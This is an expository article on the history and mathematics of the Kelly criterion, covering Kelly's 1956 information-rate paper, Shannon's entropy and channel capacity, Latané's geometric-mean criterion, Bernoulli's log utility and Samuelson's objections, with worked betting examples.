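# The Kelly criterion: its origin at Bell Labs in 1956 and its early theory

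## Bell Labs, Shannon's theory and the question Kelly asked

The Kelly criterion is a rule for sizing a long series of bets or investments when winnings can be reinvested. A bettor following it chooses each stake to maximize the expected logarithm of his capital. The rule comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, a ten-page paper published in 1956 by John L. Kelly Jr., a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm. Kelly showed that a gambler with advance but unreliable news of the results can make his money grow exponentially. If the odds are fair, meaning that a winning one-dollar bet returns one dollar divided by the probability of the outcome, his maximum growth rate equals the rate at which his source of news transmits information. Henry Latané arrived at the same rule for investors by a different route, and in 1961 Leo Breiman proved in what sense it outperforms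 every other strategy.

Kelly came to the problem through television research. According to the contributors' note in The Bell System Technical Journal (1956), the Navy commissioned him as a pilot in 1944 and he served three years. He then earned three physics degrees at the University of Texas, the last a doctorate in 1953, and joined the television research department at Bell Labs that year. There he did experiments on the nature of television pictures and looked for ways to apply information theory to them. The journal received his paper in March 1956 and published it in the July issue. In it, Kelly thanked R. E. Graham and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, for their help.

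An earlier draft was titled "Information Theory and Gambling", which AT&T executives rejected, according to a book review in American Scientist (2005). The reviewer wondered whether a different title might have won the paper more attention. A modest number of information theorists read it, and economists did not notice it. AT&T had some history with bookmakers. In *Fortune's Formula*, the book under review, Poundstone (2005) recounts how wire services sent race results to bookmakers over lines leased from AT&T, and how the owner of the biggest service had become the company's fifth largest customer by the mid-1930s. Kelly's paper never mentions these services, and the private wire in his first example carries baseball scores.

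### Shannon's measure of information

The "information rate" in Kelly's title is a technical quantity from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon set aside what messages mean and considered only that the sender selects each one from a set of possible messages, so the engineer has to build a system that works for any of them. The more uncertain the choice, the more the receiver learns from the message.

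Shannon measured this openness by the entropy. If a symbol X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A symbol that comes out 0 nine times in ten and 1 otherwise has 0.469 bits, and a symbol that everyone knows beforehand has none. These figures have a practical meaning. Anyone who wants to store a thousand of the nine-to-one symbols can, with a good enough code, get by with about 469 binary digits, because almost all the probability lies on sequences with close to a hundred 1s, and there are only about 2⁴⁶⁹ of those.

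On a noisy channel the received symbol Y need not match the sent symbol X. Shannon imagined a line that carries 1,000 equally likely binary digits a second, of which noise flips one in a hundred. It is tempting to put the rate at 990 bits a second. But the receiver does not know which ten digits are wrong. The same subtraction would also credit a dead line, whose output had nothing to do with its input, with 500 bits a second, since half the digits would agree by luck. Shannon subtracted the uncertainty that remains after reception, which he named the equivocation:

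H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x|y).

Here p(x, y) is the probability that x goes in and y comes out, and p(x|y) is the probability that x went in, given that y came out. The remainder is the rate of transmission, which textbooks now call mutual information:

R = H(X) − H(X|Y).

The line with 1 percent errors has an equivocation of 0.081 bits per digit, so it transmits 919 bits a second, while the dead line transmits none.

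With worse noise, one digit in ten might arrive flipped. If the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often, H(X) is one bit per symbol. The receiver can be 90 percent sure of each digit that arrives, so the equivocation is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.469 bits per symbol. R is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per symbol.

Suppose that on the same line the sender uses 0 nine times in ten. The entropy of the input drops to 0.469 bits. A 0 arrives 82 percent of the time and is correct with probability 0.81/0.82, or 0.988, which leaves 0.095 bits of uncertainty. A received 1 is equally likely to be a 1 that got through (0.1 × 0.9) or a 0 that flipped (0.9 × 0.1), which leaves a full bit of uncertainty. The equivocation is 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.258 bits, and R is only 0.469 − 0.258 = 0.211.

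The rate therefore depends on how the sender chooses inputs as well as on the channel. Shannon defined the channel capacity, C, as the largest rate over all possible ways of choosing the input, so it depends only on the channel. For the line with 10 percent errors, the capacity is 0.531 bits, which the sender achieves by using both inputs equally often. This follows from writing the rate as R = H(Y) − H(Y|X). The noise fixes H(Y|X) at 0.469 bits whatever the sender does, and H(Y) reaches its maximum of one bit when both inputs are equally likely.

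Capacity matters because of a theorem Shannon proved about codes. If a source produces information no faster than the capacity, some code can transmit its output with as low an error rate as desired. Above the capacity no code can do this, and the equivocation is at least as large as the amount by which the source's rate exceeds the capacity. A thousand symbols on the 10 percent line can thus carry about 530 digits almost without error. Repeating each digit is a much slower way to reduce errors. If the sender transmits every digit three times and the receiver goes with the majority, the error rate falls to 2.8 percent. Sending it five times lowers the rate to 0.9 percent, but each symbol then carries only a fifth of a digit, and further repetition slows transmission even more.

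The theorem assumes that someone is free to design the code and that the sender and receiver can accept delay, since codes this good work on long blocks of symbols. Shannon's proof does not give an example of such a code. He averaged the frequency of errors over a large group of codes, showed that the average was tiny, and concluded that at least one code in the group had to have an error rate that low.

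### Rates where nobody codes

Kelly reported that engineers had designed radar detectors to have the largest possible rate of transmission, R, and wrote that "without further analysis such a procedure is unjustified". Maximizing R here amounts to minimizing the equivocation, because the designer cannot control the entropy of what is in the sky. But only the coding theorem had given R its significance, and that theorem concerns what a well-chosen code can achieve. It does not apply to a system in which nobody can use a code, such as radar, where the aircraft does not encode its position for the detector.

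He gave no numerical case, but the lopsided channel above supplies one. Suppose 1 stands for an aircraft and 0 for an empty sky, and the radar is wrong one time in ten, so that R is 0.211 bits per look. Suppose also that the operator only wants to make as few errors as possible. Without the radar, he would say "empty" every time and be wrong 10 percent of the time. With the radar he can do no better, because when it reports an aircraft, there is only an even chance that one is there. Now suppose a missed aircraft is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Without the radar, his best policy is to sound the alarm every time, for an average loss equal to 0.9 false alarms per look. Following the radar reduces the average loss to 0.19. The rate of transmission is the same in both cases, but the radar is useful only in the second.

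The radar operator's penalties are an example of what Kelly called a cost function, which assigns each pair of symbols a number for how bad it is to receive one when the sender sent the other. The better system is then the one with the lower average cost. Kelly granted that the general problem of valuing an error-prone system seemed to have no other solution. He suggested that the numbers might come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives numerical values from a person's choices among gambles. But he did not want this solution, because the costs generally depend on matters outside the system, such as what an undetected bomber would do, and not on the probabilities that describe it. There is therefore no reason for their average to coincide with Shannon's rate. He also thought the approach "too general to shed any light" on communication, since a cost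 function can be used to analyze nearly any human activity.

His positive argument is looser. Kelly thought the distinguishing feature of a communication system was that someone at the receiving end could profit from knowing the input, or even from having a better estimate of its probabilities. An arbitrary channel with an arbitrary table of costs need not have this feature. He admitted that he had no exact definition of a communication system, so he could not test whether a given combination was one. This part of the paper therefore gives a motive more than a proof, and it gives the radar designer no reason to discard a good table of costs. Kelly had the narrower aim of finding a realistic situation, without any coding, in which Shannon's rate would measure something people plainly want.

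Kelly settled on a gambler with a private wire. The gambler hears the results before they become common knowledge, while he can still bet at the original odds, but noise on the wire garbles some of what he hears. Nobody encodes anything, and the gambler acts on each symbol as it arrives. He can also profit from a tip that only shifts the probabilities. The received 1 in the earlier example, which raises the chance of an outcome from 10 percent to 50, was useless to the operator who counted his errors. But at fair odds, a winning one-dollar bet on an outcome with a 10 percent chance returns ten dollars, so a gambler who has received that 1 gets back five dollars on average for every dollar he stakes.

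### Capital that multiplies

Kelly used the law of large numbers to work out what happens to the gambler's capital over many bets. When the same chance experiment is repeated independently many times, the average of the results approaches the expected value with probability one. Exceptions are possible in principle, such as a fair coin landing heads forever, but their total probability is zero. The law concerns averages, and therefore sums, but the capital of a gambler who reinvests his winnings grows or shrinks by multiplication.

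A gambler stakes all his money on each of a series of bets, and each bet multiplies his stake by 1.6 or 0.5 with equal probability. The arithmetic mean of the two factors is 1.05, an apparent profit of 5 percent per bet. If he starts with $100, the four equally likely outcomes after two bets are $256, $80, $80 and $25. Their average is $110.25, which matches 5 percent compounded twice, but three of the four are losses. One win and one loss together multiply his capital by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is equivalent to a factor of √0.8 ≈ 0.894 per bet. This is the geometric mean, found by raising each factor to the power of its probability and multiplying the results.

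The gap is much wider after 100 bets. The expected capital is about $13,150, but a gambler who wins 50 times and loses 50 times has a seventh of a cent left. He needs at least 60 wins to come out ahead, and the chance of that is under 3 percent. Nearly all of the expected value comes from a few extremely lucky runs.

The law of large numbers applies to the logarithm of the gambler's capital, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. In the example, log₂ 1.6 is 0.678 and log₂ 0.5 is −1, so their average is −0.161, and with probability one the logarithm of the gambler's capital falls by an average of 0.161 per bet in the long run. This long-run average is the growth rate, G, and it equals the logarithm of the geometric mean. Kelly wrote that he used the logarithm only because the law of large numbers applies to it, and that his choice had nothing to do with how much his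 gambler valued money.

The gambler cannot change the bet's two factors, but he can change how much of his capital he stakes. If he stakes a quarter of it each time and keeps the rest, a win multiplies the whole by 1.15 and a loss by 0.875. The product of the two is slightly more than 1.006, so his money now grows on the same bet that was ruining him.

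## Kelly's derivation: from a noisy wire to a betting rule

Kelly began with a wire that never makes a mistake. It carries the results of baseball games between two equally matched teams, and the gambler can still bet at even money, so a winning dollar returns two. He already knows each result, so he would probably bet everything he has. His capital doubles every time, and after n bets he has 2ⁿ times what he started with. With one game a week, the wire is as good as an investment that pays 100 percent interest a week, compounded weekly. In symbols, the growth rate is

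G = lim (1/n) log₂(Vₙ/V₀) as n → ∞,

where V₀ is the starting capital and Vₙ the capital after n bets. Here G is 1, or one doubling per bet. The wire also happens to transmit one bit per game.

### A wire that is sometimes wrong

Now suppose each report is wrong with probability p and right with probability q = 1 − p. If q is more than one half, betting everything on every report still gives the highest expected capital, (2q)ⁿ times the starting capital after n bets. But one wrong report leaves the gambler with nothing, and if he plays indefinitely, the probability of eventually getting one is 1. The UCLA statistician Ferguson, in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, works out a 20-day version in which each bet wins with probability 2/3. Betting everything multiplies the expected fortune by 315, but the chance of having any money at the end is 0.03 percent.

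Kelly therefore had the gambler bet a fixed fraction f of his capital each time. A win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so after W wins and L losses

Vₙ = (1 + f)ᵂ (1 − f)ᴸ V₀.

By the law of large numbers, the share of wins approaches q and the share of losses approaches p. With probability one, then,

G = q log₂(1 + f) + p log₂(1 − f).

The slope of this curve is zero where q/(1 + f) = p/(1 − f), which gives f = q − p. Kelly got there without calculus, by a fact he used again for the general case. If some positive numbers must add up to a fixed total, and each has a fixed weight, then the weighted sum of their logarithms is largest when the numbers are proportional to the weights. The factors 1 + f and 1 − f always add up to 2, and their weights are q and p, so the gambler should make them 2q and 2p. Substituting these gives

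G = q log₂ 2q + p log₂ 2p = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q.

This equals R, the rate of transmission. The 1 is the entropy of a game between equal teams, and the other two terms subtract the equivocation that Shannon had calculated for a binary line with random errors.

On a wire with 10 percent errors, the gambler bets 80 percent of his capital each time. G is 0.531, so his money grows by about 44 percent per bet. With 40 percent errors, he bets only 20 percent, and G falls to 0.029. His capital then grows by 2.03 percent per bet, as Lynn calculates in the online tutorial *The Kelly Criterion*, and takes about 34 bets to double. If he doubles his stake to 40 percent of his capital at this error rate, his growth rate drops to slightly below zero, although he still makes money on the average bet. If he halves it to 10 percent, he keeps about three quarters of the growth.

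The same calculation works for a single bet at other odds. If a winning dollar returns α dollars, the best fraction to bet is (qα − 1)/(α − 1), the average profit per dollar divided by the profit on a winning dollar. Lynn compares the coin-like bet above with a bet on a loaded die that shows a six one time in five, where a winning dollar returns six dollars. Both bets earn 20 cents per dollar on average. But the bet on the die loses four times in five, and the gambler should stake 4 percent on it, compared with 20 percent on the coin-like bet.

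### Any number of outcomes

In the general model, the wire carries news of events with several possible outcomes, not necessarily equally likely, such as horse races. Let x be the winning horse and y the symbol the gambler receives. The odds on x are α(x), and a(x|y) is the fraction of his capital he bets on x after receiving y. Kelly assumed that the races and the noise are independent from one bet to the next. He also assumed at first that there is no track take, so the track pays out all the money it collects and the reciprocals of the odds sum to one.

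In that case we can assume that the gambler bets his whole capital on every race. He can still hold money back by spreading it over all the horses in proportion to 1/α(x), because that money comes back to him whichever horse wins. Macleod and Thomison (1993), in *Entropy-Reducing Properties of Predictive Financial Models*, give an example with two outcomes at odds of 3 and 1.5. A bettor with $400 wants to stake $250 on the outcome that pays 3 and keep $150. If he instead bets $300 on that outcome and $100 on the other, he ends up with $900 or $150, the same as if he had kept the $150. Similarly, the 80 percent bet in the baseball case is the same as betting 90 percent on the reported winner and 10 percent on the other team.

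Each race multiplies the gambler's capital by a(x|y)α(x), so with probability one

G = Σ p(x, y) log₂ a(x|y) + Σ p(x) log₂ α(x).

He controls only the first sum. For any given y his fractions add up to one and their weights are the probabilities p(x|y), so he should set a(x|y) = p(x|y). In other words, when he hears y he divides his whole capital among the horses in proportion to their chances of winning, given y. The first sum then equals −H(X|Y). At fair odds α(x) is 1/p(x), the second sum is H(X), and

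G = H(X) − H(X|Y) = R.

Kelly argued that odds should tend to be fair at a track where the bettors' own stakes set them. If a horse paid more than one divided by its probability of winning, people could profit by betting on it repeatedly, and their money would bring the odds down. He thought the same feedback probably operates in stock market speculation.

R is the rate of transmission when each horse wins as often as it actually does. It can be lower than the capacity of the wire, since the gambler cannot choose how often each horse wins. If the line again has 10 percent errors and outcome 0 happens nine times in ten, the fair odds are 10/9 on 0 and 10 on 1. When the gambler hears a 1, he bets half his capital on each outcome, which multiplies his capital by 5 if the outcome is 1 and by 0.56 if it is 0. When he hears a 0, he bets 98.8 percent on 0 and the rest on 1, which multiplies his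 capital by 1.098 or, very rarely, by 0.122. His growth rate is 0.211, equal to R, while the capacity of the line is 0.531.

For the equally matched teams, the gambler's growth rate equals the channel's capacity, which may be why later accounts confuse the two. The reviewer in *American Scientist* described the growth rate as the capacity of a hypothetical channel. In the lecture slides *Information Theory*, Tune (2013) writes in a single sentence both that the capacity is an upper bound on the gain from a private wire and that the gain equals the capacity.

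### Odds that do not match the probabilities

The formula for G also applies when the track's odds reflect the wrong probabilities, as long as the track still takes no cut. The odds appear only in the second sum, which the gambler cannot influence, so he ignores them and bets in proportion to p(x|y), as before.

Ferguson and Gilstein (1985) give an example of this in *Optimal Investment Policies for the Horse Race Model*. Three horses win with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and pay 100, 10 and 1.5, odds so generous that their reciprocals sum to less than one. The bettor should put 10, 30 and 60 percent of his capital on them. If the odds on the outsider then rise from 100 to 1,000, he should leave his bet alone, because multiplying the odds by ten adds the same amount to the logarithm of his capital whenever that horse wins, however much he has staked on it.

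The odds affect the gambler's net risk even though they don't change how he splits his capital. Suppose two teams are equally matched but the posted odds are 4 on one and 4/3 on the other. Without a wire, the gambler bets half his capital on each team. At even money the two bets would cancel, leaving him with no risk. At these odds they either double his capital or cut it by a third, which is the same as staking a third of it on the team that pays 4 and keeping the rest.

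This gambler has a growth rate of 0.208 without inside information. With the 10 percent wire, his growth rate is 0.739, and the difference is 0.531, which is again R. Kelly showed that the wire adds R to the gambler's growth rate for any odds whose reciprocals sum to one. He also showed that the growth rate without a wire is lowest, at zero, when the odds are fair, so any departure from fair odds helps a gambler who knows the true probabilities.

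### When the track takes a cut

A real track keeps part of the stakes, and the reciprocals of its odds sum to more than one. Spreading money over all the horses now loses some of it for certain, so the gambler has to keep a fraction b of his capital in his pocket. Kelly gave a procedure for finding b and the bets:

1. Rank the horses by p(x)α(x), the average return on a dollar, from highest to lowest.
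2. For the top t horses, add up the probabilities to get P(t) and the reciprocals of the odds to get S(t). Calculate F(t) = (1 − P(t))/(1 − S(t)), starting with F(0) = 1 for no horses. The smallest positive value of F(t) is b.
3. Stake p(x) − b/α(x) on each horse, or nothing if that is negative.

If the gambler has a wire, he uses p(x|y) in place of p(x) and goes through the steps separately for each symbol he might hear.

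Let horses A, B and C win with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and pay 3, 3 and 2. The average returns on a dollar are 1.50, 0.90 and 0.40, so the horses are already in descending order. F starts at 1, falls to 0.5/(2/3) = 0.75 when A is included, and falls to 0.2/(1/3) = 0.6 when B is added. Adding C gives no positive value, because the reciprocals of the payouts then sum to 7/6. The gambler therefore keeps 60 percent of his capital and stakes 0.5 − 0.6/3, or 30 percent, on A and 0.3 − 0.6/3, or 10 percent, on B. For C the formula gives 0.2 − 0.6/2, which is negative, so he doesn't bet on it. His growth rate is 0.0995.

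The bet on B seems odd because it loses an average of ten cents on the dollar. Without it, the gambler's best plan is to stake 25 percent of his capital on A, and his growth rate is only 0.085. The table shows what happens to each dollar of capital under the two plans.

| Winner | Probability | 25% on A | 30% on A, 10% on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| B | 0.3 | $0.75 | $0.90 |
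| C | 0.2 | $0.75 | $0.60 |

If A wins, the plans leave the gambler with the same amount. With the bet on B, he has 15 cents more when B wins and 15 cents less when C wins, and B wins more often. On average, the bet on B loses him 1 percent of his capital per race, but he can stake an extra 5 percent of his capital on A, which earns 50 cents on the dollar. His average profit per race rises from 12.5 to 14 percent of his capital.

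In *On The Positive Expected Utility of Combination Wagers*, Buraimo, Peel and Simmons prove that whenever a log-optimal strategy combines one good bet with a bet that loses money on average, the stake on the good bet and the total expected profit are both higher than if the bettor made only the good bet. The losing bet can be the larger one. In one example, the bettor stakes 1.3 times as much on a favorite with an expected loss of 1 percent as on an outsider with an expected gain of 25 percent.

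Whelan (2023), in *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin*, explains such bets as hedges. B pays off in races where A has lost and the gambler is poorer, and an extra dollar adds more to the logarithm of a small capital than to that of a large one. Long (2026), in *Single-Event Multinomial Full Kelly via Implicit State Positions*, explains the threshold by treating unbet money as a small stake on every horse, since the gambler has it whichever horse wins. The 60 percent he keeps is equivalent to stakes of 20 percent on A, 20 percent on B and 30 percent on C. His actual bets raise the stakes on A and B to their win probabilities of 50 and 30 percent. He bets nothing on C because its 30 percent already exceeds its win probability of 20 percent. A horse is worth adding if its average return on a dollar exceeds the current value of F. After A is added, F is 0.75, so B's return of 0.90 is high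 enough.

Kelly saw this consequence and pointed out that it breaks the classical gambler's rule of never making a bet that loses on average. Later readers have missed it. According to the review in American Scientist, his method naturally puts nothing into an asset with a negative expected return. Whelan treats the restriction to two outcomes as a limitation of the Kelly criterion, although Kelly's paper gives the solution for any number of outcomes. The gambler still needs at least one good bet, and should stay out of the race if every horse is a losing bet on average.

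For the same reason, R is no longer the value of the wire once the track takes a cut. Suppose two teams are equally matched and a winning $1 bet returns $1.90. A wire whose reports are right 52 percent of the time transmits about 0.001 bits per game, but betting $1 on them returns 98.8 cents on average, so the gambler does best to ignore them. Kelly acknowledged that his formulas for this case had a less direct meaning in information theory.

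All these results assume that the gambler has the probabilities right. Whelan considered bettors who wrongly believe they know better than a bookmaker whose odds reflect the true probabilities. These bettors lose more with the combined bets than they would by sizing each bet on its own, because the combined bets are larger.

### The limits Kelly stated

Kelly argued for maximizing G by comparing two gamblers in a game that never ends. The one who bets the fraction f = q − p will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a rival who bets any other fixed fraction, and will stay ahead. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (Busseti, Ryu and Boyd, 2016) gives the modern version, which covers any set of fixed bets. The logarithm of the ratio between the two fortunes drifts upward without limit, so the ratio goes to infinity with probability one. Kelly conceded that a game with a fixed number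 of bets is different. The best stake then depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke, and someone who cares only about the average outcome might reasonably bet everything.

Kelly's reason for using the logarithm disappears if the gambler cannot reinvest his winnings. In Kelly's example, a gambler's wife lets him bet only one dollar a week, however much he has won. His winnings then add up instead of multiplying, so the law of large numbers applies to the dollars themselves, and he should maximize his expected profit each week. With the three horses above, he would put the whole dollar on A and make 50 cents a week on average. If he moved 25 cents to B, he would average only 35 cents. Given enough weeks, betting the whole dollar on A puts him ahead of anyone who divides it differently, again with probability one. The gambler's long-run aim is the same whether or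 not he can reinvest, but the average he should maximize is different.

Kelly wrote that the theory could be applied elsewhere in economics only if the investor can reinvest his profits and vary the amount he puts into each option. The "channel" could then be all the inside information he has. The formulas also treat the odds as given, so the gambler's capital must be small enough not to move them, as Macleod and Thomison note. In their example of a $300 pool, a bettor who shifts $4 of his $10 lowers the odds on his favored outcome from 3 to 2.92. Exponential growth would eventually make any gambler's capital too large to meet this condition.

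The most important restriction is that Kelly compared his gambler only with people who stake the same fractions every time they hear the same symbol. His proof doesn't cover someone who bets more after a loss or turns cautious once ahead. Kelly wrote that theorems remained to be proved showing "in what sense, if any" his strategy was better than these. The reviewer in American Scientist nevertheless credited him with proving that his investor would eventually overtake anyone using any other strategy. Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) later extended the comparison to strategies that change with past results.

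## Latané's independent route: the geometric mean

Kelly suggested that investors who reinvest their profits might use his theory, but he worked out only the gambler's case. Henry Latané started with the investor in *Rational Decision Making in Portfolio Management* (1957), his doctoral dissertation in economics at the University of North Carolina. In its opening chapter, he reaches the rule by asking what a portfolio manager should aim for, and he mentions neither Kelly nor information theory. He published the argument in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1959.

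Latané assumed that the manager has a table showing what each available portfolio would return under each state of business, and how likely each state is. He granted that filling in this table is by far the hardest part of the job, and addressed only how to choose a portfolio once the table is complete. The manager faces the same table in every period and reinvests everything. Latané called the periods years, though for a floor trader they might be days.

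### Goal, subgoal and criterion

The manager's goal is to have as much wealth as possible after n years, where n is large. He cannot choose a portfolio by this goal alone, because the best one depends on events that have not happened yet. Latané therefore looked for a subgoal that the manager can be sure of achieving when he chooses. He illustrated the candidate subgoals with a game in which a gambler puts all his money on the same color at every toss of a fair coin. The table shows what each color returns per dollar.

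| Color | Heads | Tails | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2.50 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Blue | 2.25 | 0.50 | 1.375 | 1.061 |
| Green | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.146 |
| Black | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.015 | 1.015 |

A gambler who considers only the worst outcome chooses black, and one who considers only the best chooses red. Latané rejected both rules because each ignores half the payoff table. Preparing for the worst would make sense if an opponent controlled the coin, but nobody does. He also rejected choosing the least variable return, since the gambler would then refuse to bet, even though black makes money whichever way the coin lands. A gambler who wants the highest expected wealth bets on blue every time, because switching even once would lower his expectation.

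Latané preferred another subgoal, which was to maximize the probability of ending up with more than any other specified choice would have produced. He called this probability P'. For each color, P' is the chance that the color turns out to have been the best of the four.

| Tosses | Red | Blue | Green | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.50 |
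| 4 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.31 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.010 | 0.988 | 0.002 |

Green's chance of being best fluctuates at first because green is best only when heads make up between 35.5 and 61.7 percent of the tosses. One toss or three tosses cannot produce a share in that range. In 100 tosses, green is best if there are 36 to 61 heads. If a life insurance company faced the same odds over its next 50 yearly choices, green would be best with probability 0.92.

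Latané's criterion for achieving this subgoal was to maximize the geometric mean return. The logarithm of that mean is Kelly's growth rate, so the two rules select the same portfolio.

### Why P' tends to one

Suppose one gambler always bets on green and another always bets on blue. Each head multiplies the ratio of the green bettor's fortune to the blue bettor's by 1.75/2.25, and each tail multiplies it by 0.75/0.50. The natural logarithm of the ratio therefore changes by −0.251 or +0.405, for an expected change of +0.077 per toss. By the law of large numbers, the average change over n tosses approaches 0.077 as n grows, so the probability that the green bettor is behind tends to zero.

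The same argument works for any two portfolios A and B. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are their returns in year i, and their growth rates are G(A) and G(B), then

(1/n) log(wealth from A / wealth from B) = (1/n) Σ log(Aᵢ/Bᵢ) → G(A) − G(B).

If A has the higher geometric mean, the limit is positive, and the chance that A is ahead after n years tends to one. By Chebyshev's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, the chance that A is behind is at most σ²/(nμ²), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log(Aᵢ/Bᵢ). For green and blue this bound is about 18/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The bound is loose, since after 100 tosses it is about 0.18 and the actual chance is 0.0105.

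When two strategies have similar growth rates, μ is small, so n has to be very large. On Kelly's wire with 40 percent errors, the log-optimal gambler stakes 20 percent of his capital. He needs about 1,050 bets, or 20 years at one bet a week, before he is 95 percent likely to be ahead of a rival who stakes 10 percent. According to *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, a paper in Management Science, the long run can be quite long for risky business ventures and undiversified speculative investments, but a moderate number of plays can be enough when risk is low.

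P' must be interpreted carefully when the gambler can choose from a range of stakes. On the same wire, 20 percent turns out to have been the best stake only if exactly 60 percent of the bets win. The chance of that is 8 percent over 100 bets, and it tends to zero as the number of bets grows. Over many bets, the log-optimal gambler will almost certainly beat any one rival specified in advance, but he will also almost certainly find afterwards that some slightly different stake would have done better.

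### Bernoulli's logarithm

The geometric mean had entered the theory of risk more than two centuries earlier. Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, in English 1954), argued that people should judge a gamble by the usefulness, or utility, of the money to them. He thought it highly probable that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. If wealth x grows by dx, utility y then grows by dy = b dx/x, where b is a constant. Adding up these small gains from a starting fortune a gives

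y = b log(x/a).

Maximizing the expected value of this utility is the same as maximizing the geometric mean of the possible fortunes. One of Bernoulli's examples is a merchant with 4,000 ducats at home and goods worth 8,000 ducats abroad, which he has to bring back by sea. One ship in ten sinks. If he sends everything on one ship, his fortune will be 12,000 with probability 0.9 and 4,000 with probability 0.1. The geometric mean is 10,751, so Bernoulli valued the cargo at 6,751 ducats. Dividing it between two ships raises its value to 7,033, although the expected amount that arrives is 7,200 either way.

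Bernoulli's rule applies to a merchant making a single decision, whether or not he ever ships anything again. Bernoulli's utility also makes green the best choice for a single toss of Latané's coin, even though green cannot turn out to be the best color after one toss. Latané's reason for choosing green depends on many tosses and assumes nothing about how much each extra dollar is worth to the investor. He noted that an investor with Bernoulli's utility would also choose the portfolio with the greatest P'.

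Latané's reason is closer to Kelly's, since both rest on the law of large numbers. But Kelly considered a game that never ends, while Latané asked who was more likely to be ahead at a particular date, which is a more natural question for someone with an investment horizon.

Bernoulli was not committed to the logarithm. He quoted with approval a 1728 letter in which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer proposed that utility might be proportional to the square root of wealth. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* points out that this shows Bernoulli was not arguing from growth over time, because a square root does not turn a product of returns into a sum. Cramer's function also gives a simple case where Latané's rule and expected utility disagree.

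### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted that P' tends to one. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), he conceded that someone who maximizes the mean logarithm of wealth will beat him "with odds that go to one". In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted in 2011), he had disputed the further belief that, over a long enough sequence, the same strategy must also give an investor the highest expected utility, or nearly so. It need not, however long the sequence is, because P' measures only how likely one strategy is to finish ahead of another, while expected utility also depends on how far ahead it finishes.

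Suppose Latané's gambler has Cramer's utility, the square root of his final wealth. He dislikes risk and would refuse any fair bet. For one toss, his expected utility is

- blue: ½√2.25 + ½√0.50 = 1.1036
- green: ½√1.75 + ½√0.75 = 1.0945

The tosses are independent and the square root of a product is the product of the square roots, so each toss multiplies blue's expected utility by one fixed factor and green's by another. After 100 tosses, blue's expected utility is (1.1036/1.0945)¹⁰⁰, or about 2.3, times green's. The ratio keeps growing with more tosses, even as the chance that green is ahead approaches one.

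Blue's advantage comes from rare runs of luck. It beats green only if at least 62 of the 100 tosses are heads. The probability of that is about 1 percent, but those runs account for about nine-tenths of blue's expected utility. If the gambler starts with one dollar, he values 100 tosses on blue as much as a guaranteed $362 million, and 100 tosses on green as much as a guaranteed $69 million. He would be making a mistake by his own standards if he switched to green because it will almost certainly finish ahead.

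More cautious investors can have the opposite complaint. William Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, discusses letters in which Samuelson imagined an investor called Harriet, whose utility is −1/w when her wealth is w. She can hold cash or a stock that, with equal probability, turns each dollar into $4 or 25 cents. The log-optimal strategy is to keep half her wealth in the stock, which gives a geometric mean return of 1.25 per period. Harriet prefers to hold two-ninths. If she holds half instead, her wealth is multiplied by 2.5 or 0.625, and her expected utility is the same as if she held only cash. Moving from two-ninths to half costs her the equivalent of 10 percent of her wealth in every period. Samuelson stressed that repetition does not reduce such losses.

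In an earlier paper, *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he raised a different problem with choosing whatever will probably leave a person better off. The choices can form a cycle. Suppose three portfolios have the returns below in three equally likely states of business.

| Portfolio | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| C | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

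Over one year, B beats A with probability 2/3, C beats B with probability 2/3, and A beats C with probability 2/3. Latané's criterion avoids this cycle because he applied it only to long sequences, in which the geometric mean determines the winner. Geometric means are numbers, so they can always be ranked consistently, and here all three are equal.

Latané had already noticed that P' and expected utility can conflict. He imagined a gambler who values having two dollars three times as much as having one, and who can stake everything on each toss of a fair coin, doubling his money or losing it all. Each toss multiplies his expected utility by 1.5, but his chance of having anything left after n tosses is 1 in 2ⁿ. Latané admitted that these preferences might not be realistic, since they would presumably change as the gambler won. He took the near certainty of ruin as a reason to maximize P' instead.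 But this assumes that what almost always happens should decide the choice, which Samuelson denied. Latané required a rational subgoal to be "logically coupled" with the goal of maximum wealth, but did not try to define the phrase rigorously.

### The defenders' reply

Ziemba, who defends the Kelly criterion and has used it in his own betting, accepts Samuelson's points as theoretically correct. He illustrates one of them with a simulation of 700 bets that return an average of $1.14 per dollar staked. In 166 of 1,000 trials, log-optimal betting turned $1,000 into more than $100,000, and the median result was $17,269. But in the worst trial the bettor finished with $18. Ziemba defends the rule by saying that nobody had claimed it was best for every utility function. He also passes on Mike Stutzer's suggestion that Samuelson was answering a claim or conjecture in Latané's 1959 article, probably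 in a footnote, and that later readers wrongly used Samuelson's criticism against sound results about growth.

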